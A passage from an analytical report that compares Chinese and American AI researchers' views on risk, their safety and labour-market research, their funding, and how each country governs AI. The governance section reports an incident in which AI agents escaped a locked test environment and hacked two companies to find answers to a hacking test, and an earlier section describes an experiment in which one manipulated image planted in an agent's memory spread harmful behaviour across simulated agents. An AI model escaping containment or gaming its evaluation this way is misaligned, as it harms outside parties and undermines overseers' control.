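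Even among the engineers and academics, most agreed that technical researchers should care about catastrophic risks, as did 77% of all participants. It is easy to agree with this, and we can't tell from the survey how many of those who agreed had done anything about the risks.

Belief in AGI has a similar effect in the UCL data. About half of respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who expects AI to speed up its own development and doesn't seem alarmed, seems to have a similar outlook.

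The surveys lend some support to the view that American laboratories are the exception. Researchers' beliefs about AGI, and whether they work on safety, predict their opinions better than whether they work at a university or a company. If the San Francisco area has an unusual number of believers in AGI and safety specialists, opinions there will differ from those in Beijing, but also from those in Munich or Chicago.

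### Researchers who move between countries

Comparing Chinese and American researchers is complicated because many of them are the same people at different stages of their careers. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* that half of the American AI workforce and two thirds of the graduate students in AI-related programmes had come from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among researchers at American institutions who wrote the strongest papers at NeurIPS in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

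An explanation based on national character is very hard to defend, because if growing up in China made people indifferent to society's problems, more than a third of the leading researchers in America should be indifferent too. Perhaps they are, and the researchers in America who appear on podcasts and lobby Congress mostly grew up elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured this. Interviewing Chinese-born engineers in Silicon Valley could take as little as a week and would provide a better control group than Lambert's memory of his American colleagues.

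In 2021, members of Zwetsloot's team also published a survey of machine-learning researchers' views on governance. They received answers from 524 people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, a response rate of 17%. Respondents rated the risks from competition between the United States and China low compared with other problems, as one might expect from people whose co-authors and students come from both countries. But the team collected the answers in 2019, before American restrictions on chips and Chinese restrictions on travel, and researchers in either country might rate the risk higher today.

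Migration is also changing. According to MacroPolo, the share of top researchers who work in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese graduates now stay at home or return, and the new travel rules will make leaving harder. But most Chinese researchers already in the United States stay there. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and a colleague traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still in the country in 2025.

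One consequence is that old survey results will become a worse guide to current opinion. The "Asian" respondents of 2016 probably included many people who would go on to work in America, whereas a sample collected today would include far more who never left Asia. Another is that opinions will have fewer ways to spread between countries. A student who spends five years in Berkeley hears the arguments about AI risk whether or not she wants to, and may take them home. Researchers who never leave China can read the same arguments on X, but they presumably face less pressure from friends and colleagues to take a position.

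### A survey that could settle the question

To answer Lambert's question, researchers could survey the contributors that Chinese and American laboratories often list in their models' technical reports, along with a matching group from universities. They would need to offer the questionnaire in Chinese as well as English, and pay people without collecting a WeChat ID or anything else that could identify them. They would also have to record each person's age, country of first degree, current country and years since moving. Otherwise a difference between Chinese interns and American staff in their thirties would look like a difference between countries.

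The order of the questions also matters. An open question such as UCL's should come first, before other questions can suggest answers, and a blank answer should count as a result. Respondents would then give their probabilities and say how much thought they had given the subject. Finally, they would report whether they had done research on AI's social effects, spoken about them in public or tried to influence a decision. This would distinguish people who worry privately and do nothing from people who have never considered the matter.

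None of this would stop frightened people from hiding their opinions, but a survey method called a list experiment can estimate how many do. Researchers split respondents at random into two groups. People in one group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals which ones. The other group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government is not doing enough to protect workers from AI." If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% agree when asked directly, about 25% are hiding their opinion.

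A list experiment needs many participants. With 300 in each group, the estimate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points, and reducing that to five points would take about 3,000 in each. The teams that train China's leading models are too small for that, so the method could detect widespread fear among them but not a modest amount.

Getting companies to cooperate would also be difficult. Those that put press officers in meetings with visitors are unlikely to welcome an anonymous questionnaire about whether their products will cause unemployment, and American companies might not either. A team with members at both Chinese and American universities would have the best chance, though Chinese respondents might trust a foreign organiser more on some questions and less on others.

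A cheaper first step would be to reanalyse existing answers. The UCL team has responses from some 300 people working in China, and could compare their worries, the questions they left blank and their views on responsibility with those of nearly a thousand people in the United States. AI Impacts has put anonymised answers from its 2023 survey online, including those on how much thought people had given to smarter-than-human machines. It has also run a newer round. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked an online forum for recent data, and Grace replied that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon. If that round records where people work as well as where they studied, it could at least show whether Chinese graduates who stayed in China answer differently from those who left.

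## Whether researchers in different countries do different work on safety and economics

Publication records cover researchers who ignore surveys, but a paper is weaker evidence of concern than it seems. A doctoral student may study attacks on chatbots because the topic is easy to publish, and an engineer who worries a lot about unemployment may never write about it. Paper counts can show whether people in China and the United States work on different questions, but they show much less about what those people think.

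### China's sudden lead in responsible AI

A Georgetown University estimate put safety research at about 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. More recent figures appear to reverse this. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts papers at six leading conferences on responsible AI, which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. The United States had 788 such papers in 2024 and 394 in 2025, while China's total rose from 322 to 812.

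Taken literally, this would mean that Chinese researchers more than doubled their output in a year while American researchers halved theirs. It would also mean that China became the world leader in these subjects just before the travellers of 2026 arrived and found so little interest in them.

The Stanford team collected papers from the conferences' websites and searched them for keywords. People checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest by reading their titles and abstracts. Stanford HAI's published keyword list is broad. "Attacks" and "fraud detection" put a paper under security, while "causality" and "audit" put it under transparency. A paper on detecting credit card fraud could count as responsible AI if it passed the language model's check. The list has no term for unemployment, wages or concentrated power, so a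 paper on those subjects would count only if it contained another keyword, such as "justice".

However, a loose list of keywords inflates the count in every year alike, so it can't by itself explain the drop from 788 to 394. Something else must have changed between the two years, either in the research or in the counting. The most obvious possibility is how the team assigned papers to countries, which its description of the method doesn't explain.

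There are good reasons to doubt these counts. The total number of responsible AI papers rose by only 19%, from 1,278 to 1,521, so almost all of the change is a shift between two countries. The American figure fell to exactly half, which may be a coincidence but is worth checking. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which made its own count across machine-learning and ethics conferences, found 580 papers in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 on safety, the largest part of responsible AI research. It would be odd if American work in the wider field had halved in the same year.

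China's overall lead in AI publications is too old to explain the reversal in responsible AI, which Stanford HAI calls sharp but consistent with that lead. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China's output of AI publications had reached the American level by 2006 and was three times the American level in 2025. If a large total were enough to put China ahead in responsible AI, China would have been ahead in 2024 too.

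Double counting doesn't explain much either. The ten leading countries' figures for 2025 add up to 1,811, more than the total of 1,521, because a paper with authors in two countries counts for both. But few papers have authors in both China and the United States. The magazine WIRED counted only 141 such papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 3%, according to Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*.

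### What steadier figures suggest

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown, uses a trained model to find safety articles in a much larger collection that includes journals. Its latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, are 11,829 safety articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors. ETO reports that the American number grew by 66% over those years and the Chinese number by 365%.

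If the number of safety articles from each country had grown at a steady rate, American researchers would have published about 2,500 in 2024 and Chinese researchers about 2,100. In 2025 China would have led by roughly 2,900 to 2,800. It's therefore quite plausible that China overtook the United States at about the time Stanford HAI says it did, though by a few per cent rather than two to one.

One obvious cause of such a gradual change is that more Chinese researchers are staying in China, as data from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also suggest. When a student who would once have written a safety paper at Berkeley writes it at Tsinghua, the paper moves from the American count to the Chinese count, although nobody's interests have changed.

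ETO's figures are also hard to compare over time. *The state of global AI safety research* put American authors' share of safety articles at 40% for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at 30% for 2018 to 2023. The latest figure, for 2019 to 2024, is 21%. China stayed at 12% throughout. These periods overlap too much for changes in research alone to explain the American fall. The number of American articles fell from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) in the middle period to 11,829 in the latest, when it should have risen because 2024, a much busier year, replaced 2018. ETO must have changed how it identifies safety articles or authors' countries, or lost some of that information. It warns that its numbers are estimates, that some articles lack authors' countries, and that it leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

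### How much of each country's work is about safety

China produces far more AI research of every kind, so a larger number of safety papers may not mean a greater interest in safety. To judge interest, we need to compare each country's number of safety papers with its total number of AI papers.

Across the whole AI literature, an American paper was still roughly four times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety in 2024. This estimate combines ETO's counts with Stanford HAI's finding that Chinese authors contributed to 17.8% of the world's English-language AI publications that year and Americans to 7.3%. The ratio is close to the one in the old Georgetown estimate, but it is rough because it mixes two databases, and the country is unknown for 39% of the publications in one of them.

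By contrast, *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) found that China had become the largest contributor to NeurIPS, a top AI conference. Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among NeurIPS authors, followed by Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 entries for China and 9,058 for the United States. These must be counts of authors, since the conference accepted fewer than 5,300 papers.

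If responsible AI made up the same share of everyone's work, China should therefore have led by about a third in 2025, but Stanford HAI has it leading by more than double. The other five conferences may have a higher proportion of Chinese authors, which would narrow the gap. Even so, unless the 2025 count is badly wrong, Chinese researchers at the leading conferences are at least as likely as Americans to work on responsible AI.

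The two comparisons are compatible. China publishes a huge number of papers that apply AI to particular industries, and these probably lower the share of its whole literature that is about safety. Such papers matter less at NeurIPS, where the authors are more like the people who train frontier models.

### Different subjects within safety

Countries differ more in which harms their researchers study than in how many papers they write. *Whose fairness?* (2026) looked at research on bias in AI, such as when a system treats one group of people worse than another.

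| What was counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI papers at six conferences, 2024 | 788 | 322 |
| Responsible AI papers at six conferences, 2025 | 394 | 812 |
| Safety articles in English, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Highly cited safety articles in English, 2019–2024 | 1,643 | 916 |
| Papers on bias in AI | 389 | 60 |

The gap in research on bias is the widest in the table. Britain also published more papers than China, with 79, while Germany published as many as China and India published 25. Chinese authors made only 1.5% of contributions to fairness research in general, and *Whose fairness?* suggests that they prefer technical topics and generative AI. This fits Matt White's account of the safety teams inside Chinese companies. But American law and politics give Americans particular reasons to study discrimination, and a Chinese researcher who studied how AI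 treats Uighurs would take a serious risk.

Praas and colleagues found that Europe concentrates on explainable AI, or methods for showing why a system reached its decision. Singapore ranked third in Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers from 2025, with 112, ahead of Britain with 103 and Germany with 68. India's output of safety articles grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024 in ETO's data, but its articles averaged only 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles. No African country is among the ten largest producers in any of these counts, and Japan is in the top ten only in ETO's, with 931 articles.

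Much of the Chinese work comes from universities and state institutes, which fits the view that China engages through other channels. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third worldwide in ETO's list of safety publishers, and Tsinghua has more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation. Among companies, Tencent and Alibaba each have slightly more safety articles than Meta. None of the start-ups that Western visitors toured is among the top ten companies, but neither is OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish much of their research on their own websites.

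### Whether a paper on red-teaming is engagement

In 2026 one group used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It counted 2,328 as AI safety research, using a narrower definition than ETO's. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The headline results don't separate countries, but they show what researchers who work on "safety" spend their time on.

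The largest subjects were interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Another 298 papers covered robustness (making a system work when somebody tries to fool it), and 286 covered red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). These four subjects account for almost three quarters of the total. Another 55 papers tested for dangerous abilities, and 34 dealt with models that scheme or deceive. Only 26 concerned policy and governance, and 8 concerned strategy and forecasting.

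Papers on red-teaming arguably count as engagement with long-term social risk, because no policy can keep a model from terrorists if anyone can talk it out of its safeguards. Technical papers can also reveal dangers that philosophers miss. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers in Asia who planted one manipulated image in the memory of a single AI agent. The agent passed the image on to the agents it talked to, which began to behave harmfully and passed it on in turn. In a simulation with up to a million agents, nearly all were infected within 27 to 31 rounds of conversation. This is worrying if companies will be full of AI agents, and the researchers discovered it without a theory of superintelligence.

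The counterargument is that the same skills serve very different purposes. Early robustness research was often about image classifiers that mistook one object for another. A Chinese company needs red-teaming to keep its chatbot from discussing forbidden politics, and an American one needs it to avoid embarrassing headlines, but neither purpose requires thinking about society thirty years from now.

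It seems fairest to call such papers useful for reducing long-term risk, without assuming that their writers had the risk in mind. Under that rule, the growth in Chinese papers is an encouraging sign of what China can do, but little evidence of whether their writers would have answered Lambert's question. The rule applies equally to Americans. Counting only work on policy, forecasting, deception, dangerous abilities, biological risks and the control of untrustworthy models leaves 135 of the 2,328 papers, or about 6%.

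That figure is somewhat unfair to the field, since people who write about policy rarely send their work to a machine-learning conference. Many publish at FAccT, at AIES (a conference on AI and ethics), or on websites. But *Whose Safety?* suggests that the division between technical work and social questions that visitors noticed in Beijing also exists across the field. It found that 97% of safety papers appeared at mainstream AI conferences and only 63 papers at the three ethics conferences. At the four machine-learning conferences in its sample, 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics focused on race.

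### Who pays for safety research

The group used the same classification of 55,794 papers to test whether American researchers engage with these topics because of the AI safety community. They searched the full text of each safety paper for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found one in about 600 of some 2,300 papers. Coefficient Giving, mostly under its old name, was credited in 120 papers, and the next most credited philanthropic funder in 10.

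The community's share of safety papers is shrinking as the field grows. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation on the list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search misses some links, perhaps a tenth, but too few to change the trend. Most researchers who now publish on safety at these conferences have no visible tie to the network of charities and fellowships around San Francisco and London.

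The community can explain only part of this work because it doesn't pay for most of the papers, though it may have made safety a respectable subject and still trains many of the people who do the most specialised work. Chinese researchers, who mostly lack access to the community, could therefore have joined the field for the same reasons as everyone else, such as plenty of problems to work on and the sudden popularity of chatbots. The list of safety funders may also have missed Chinese funding, since it probably wouldn't include ordinary research grants from a national science foundation.

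### How American laboratories study jobs and growth

The difference between the two countries' laboratories is much clearer in economics. American companies have hired economists, given them internal data and published the results under the companies' names.

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than four million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Software matched the conversations to the American government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, so nobody had to read them. Programming and writing accounted for nearly half of all use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. People used Claude to help them do a task in roughly 57% of cases, and handed the task over to it in 43%.

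Later that year the company had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a person working alone. From these estimates, the company calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade if everybody used them, roughly doubling the recent rate. The result depends on Claude's estimates of its own usefulness and leaves out the time people spend checking the answers.

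*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's best-known study, had people, and separately GPT-4, judge whether a language model could halve the time needed for each task in the same government catalogue without lowering quality. It concluded that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. In 2025 OpenAI and outside economists used automated sorting of messages to study what people do with ChatGPT, and found that more than 70% of the messages had nothing to do with paid work.

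These studies measure what AI could do or what people ask it to do. They can't show whether a translator lost her job, because AI companies don't have employers' payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used data from a large payroll company and found that employment had fallen, relative to other workers, among people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other economists dispute how much of this AI caused. One reply, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argues that the decline began before ChatGPT was released.

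Company research on jobs also raises a conflict of interest, because economists whose salaries depend on a product will find it hard to publish a paper saying that it destroys careers. Still, OpenAI's economists wrote in the earlier paper that the company's product might change most careers. In December 2025 WIRED reported that some of OpenAI's economic researchers had left, and that at least one had complained that the team was becoming an advocate for the company. OpenAI rejected that description and said it had widened the scope of the team's work.

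### Who studies jobs in China

Chinese researchers study the same subject, but seldom in labs that train models. At Peking University, the economist Zhang Dandan and her colleagues worked with the recruitment site Zhaopin. They scored occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and compared the scores with job advertisements going back to 2018. Demand had weakened in many of the exposed office jobs. Their method is closer to that of Brynjolfsson's team than to Anthropic's, and it has a similar weakness, because China's economy was slowing over the same years for reasons unrelated to AI.

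Large technology companies have research institutes that publish on social questions. Tencent's institute, for example, ran the survey about people's fears for their skills, which measured feelings rather than tasks. These institutes are separate from the teams that train models, so a company's engineers may never have read its research on public anxiety.

Chinese ministries mostly publish plans and lists. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security regularly recognises new occupations, which companies and industry bodies propose and experts review. Its July 2024 list of 19 included people who operate generative AI systems, presenting AI as a source of work. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Anthropic, by contrast, estimates how much AI may add to economic growth.

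No leading Chinese laboratory seems to publish a regular study of how its users' work is changing. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance all have data from their popular chatbots, though they can't see how people use copies of their open-weight models. They may see no benefit in drawing attention to the subject. A Chinese company that announced which occupations were in danger would be volunteering findings on employment, which officials consider sensitive.

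Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot in mainland China, so their studies don't fill the gap. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's latest AI Index cites Anthropic's most recent economic report, *Learning curves*, and a Microsoft study of AI use around the world, but nothing from a Chinese AI company. Stanford's researchers will naturally know American work better, but they also cited research on how the Chinese state invests in AI, so they were not ignoring China.

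Economists and policy specialists wrote most of the American studies, and the people training GPT-4 had little to do with them, so the studies don't show that American engineers care more about jobs. The two countries divide the work similarly, but American laboratories employ some of the economists. Engineers at those laboratories may at least meet the economists, and executives can quote their figures in interviews, whereas an engineer at Moonshot would have to look for Zhang Dandan's work.

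### Chen Deli's warning

The main exception is Chen Deli of DeepSeek, who gave a pessimistic speech in Wuzhen in November 2025, on a stage with the heads of several other Chinese start-ups. According to Reuters, he said AI would help people in the short term. Within five to ten years, it could become good enough to take over some of their work, and companies would have to watch for job losses. Within ten to twenty years, it could take over the rest, and society would face a "massive challenge".

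Chen's forecast is bleaker than those many American executives have made in public. He expects job losses to start later than Dario Amodei of Anthropic does, but he doesn't limit them to entry-level or office jobs.

Chen gave no method or data. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published any research to support him, or to have begun telling the public which jobs are at risk, as he wanted AI companies to do. Amodei's forecast was also an executive's judgement rather than a result from the Economic Index. But Amodei, unlike Chen, has a team of economists at his company whose findings journalists can compare with his claims.

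It is hard to tell whether Chen was unusual in holding this view or only in being invited to state it. DeepSeek's staff rarely speak in public, so the company presumably approved of the subject.

### Why Americans follow the business

Lambert found his hosts most indifferent to the business side of AI, which is also where circumstances in the United States and China differ most. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to Chinese ones. The American figure was $109.1 billion in 2024. Investors also funded 1,953 new American AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

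American researchers have many practical reasons to follow this money. The first is share ownership, since a share in a private company is worth only what the next investor will pay for it. The sums are large at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

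Fundraising also determines what research people can do, because a laboratory that raises a lot of money can buy more computing power, which lets its researchers test more ideas. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a team's experiments next year may depend on this year's negotiations with investors or a cloud company, so researchers who gossip about funding are partly talking about their own work.

Competition for staff gives American researchers another reason to follow the economics of AI. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers who may get such offers have to judge which companies will still matter in three years. So do those thinking of leaving to start a company, which is a realistic plan in the United States, where nearly 2,000 new companies received funding in one year.

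### How Chinese laboratories get their money

The 23-to-1 ratio overstates the difference between the two countries. Stanford HAI takes its data from commercial databases of deals, which record purchases of shares and miss amounts that companies don't disclose. They leave out the profits that ByteDance or Alibaba spends on training its own models. DeepSeek did not appear as a large recipient of investment while High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng also founded, was paying for it. Chinese local and central governments also invest through "guidance funds", which deal databases may record poorly. Comparisons of capital spending avoid part of this problem, and they still show American companies far ahead.

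A laboratory's source of funding probably affects what its staff talk about. Engineers at ByteDance and Alibaba work for profitable companies that set budgets internally, so they have little reason to follow venture capital. Google's engineers are in a similar position and are probably less worried about fundraising than Anthropic's. DeepSeek's founder funded the company until it began looking for outside investors in 2026.

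Z.ai and MiniMax are closer to the American pattern of financing. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising more than $500 million each, so their employees can follow their company's value daily. Moonshot depends on private investors, including Alibaba. If financing explains why American researchers focus so much on business, staff at these three companies should be the most business-minded in China. Lambert visited Z.ai and Moonshot a few months after Z.ai's listing, but he doesn't say which company's researchers shrugged.

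Share-based pay also exists outside the United States. ByteDance grants shares to employees and regularly offers to buy them back, so its share price matters to thousands of Chinese engineers. The more important difference may be who receives shares, since interns at Chinese laboratories are unlikely to own any.

This is the most convincing explanation available for Chinese researchers' indifference to the business side, because it doesn't assume they are modest, frightened or uninterested in society. But it is untested. Nobody has compared how closely interns and permanent staff at the same Chinese company follow its finances, or asked Z.ai employees whether they began following the company's finances more closely after January 2026.

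The same incentive may not encourage interest in the other economic question, how AI affects other people's jobs. Engineers whose shares rise when companies replace workers have a reason to study the labour market closely, but also a reason not to dwell on what they find. American laboratories have at least hired people to study the question and publish their findings. Chinese interns with no shares have less to lose by asking it, but nobody at work is paid to help them answer it.

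## Whether the differences change how AI is governed

China has binding national rules for AI, even though many researchers in its laboratories seem to leave society's problems to others. In the United States, researchers sign open letters and resign in protest, but the federal government mostly relies on companies' promises. Part of the explanation is that the two countries regulate different dangers, as the rules that followed particular worries show.

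### Staff letters, resignations and the White House

Staff at American laboratories have protested in writing several times. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI, asked AI companies to let people warn the public about risks without fear of punishment. Early in 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

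The largest letter followed an accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking skill. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they exploited an unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers. OpenAI paused its model training.

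A week later, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" such progress, but they didn't ask for a pause.

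*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter calling for a slowdown, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. Employees risk little by agreeing with their bosses in public, so the letter about military AI is better evidence of independence. The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

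Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September got more attention than a letter with 1,171 signatures, perhaps because resigning is a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the resignation brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes Coxon's warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

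On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for a slowdown in AI progress. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

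Members of Congress replied within hours. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, asked Amodei for his "P(doom)", his estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and demanded criminal penalties and a ban on self-improving AI, as ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Several bills were already pending. The Frontier Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. But the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and at the end of November Amodei was still urging Congress to legislate.

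The White House preferred voluntary commitments. In August it met the main companies and produced a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish the text, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model.

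Staff concerns therefore seem to have reached the president in about two months. The accord's use of outside auditors resembles Amodei's first step, and the unintended hacking it asks models to avoid closely matches the Hugging Face breach. But the White House was working on a voluntary framework before Amodei's essay, and the breach alone might have prompted the clause on hacking.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei asked for laws instead of promises. He wants companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally, and the government to be able to block training when safeguards fall behind. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic will first try a wait of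 only 14 days. The company has also delayed training its next big model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 extra staff to safety and security work.

Critics object to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown on different grounds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

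Karpf's worry about who gets heard applies to Congress too. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry's share of them rose from 13% to 37%, while academics made up 15%. American lawmakers thus hear concerns about AI largely from companies, while China's leaders hear them largely from professors.

### Expert advice and binding rules in China

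Chinese rules often begin as academic ideas and non-binding guidance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and two colleagues published an influential article on matching types of AI risk to regulatory tools. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits the article with providing the intellectual basis for the state's "classified and graded" approach to regulation. A technical committee may then turn such ideas into a framework or a recommended standard, and a regulator may later make parts of it compulsory.

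China's main binding rules date from August 2023. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must register it with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test for, covering forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, personal rights and reliability. Since 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

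Regulators can act quickly when they see a danger. Early in 2026 Chinese companies and local governments rushed to use OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a person's computer. The national cybersecurity response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data, and central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

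Some company staff take part in this process. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science* whose co-authors, including people at DeepSeek and Alibaba, praise China's rules as friendly to innovation and open models and ask for a single AI law to make them clearer. The article is about the clarity of regulation rather than catastrophic risks.

China's binding rules are strict, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that they mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risk. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, before the stronger of the two models involved had been released, so a check before public release would have come too late. Amodei's proposals cover internal training and use, so on this point they are more ambitious than China's rules.

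### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In the United States, parents did the most to warn the public about dependence on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, killed himself. Another family sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son. By then, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it.

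State legislatures passed laws in response to the alarm. Utah's law of March 2025 requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans advertising in the chat. In October 2025 California passed a wider law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours to take a break.

Chan reports that officials in China were themselves worried about dependence and child safety. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours, have a person take over when a user threatens suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering children emotional companionship. By September 2026 Chan described limits on humanlike chatbots as part of China's existing rules. These limits matter to at least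 one frontier laboratory, MiniMax, which also runs a companion app called Xingye.

China and California arrived at similar rules, including the reminders, from very different starting points. Grieving families and a regulator concerned about social order were enough to produce these rules. Frontier researchers did not lead the campaign in either country, although some American ones supplied useful evidence.

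### Loss of control over advanced AI

Runaway superintelligence has not harmed anyone, so raising this risk has depended much more on experts. In the United States, these were mainly the AI safety community and company staff. In 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported a California bill that would have made developers test their strongest models for catastrophic risks. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it and commissioned a report from academics instead. The report, published in June 2025, warned of "irreversible harms" and recommended openness and protection for whistleblowers. That September Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which included both.

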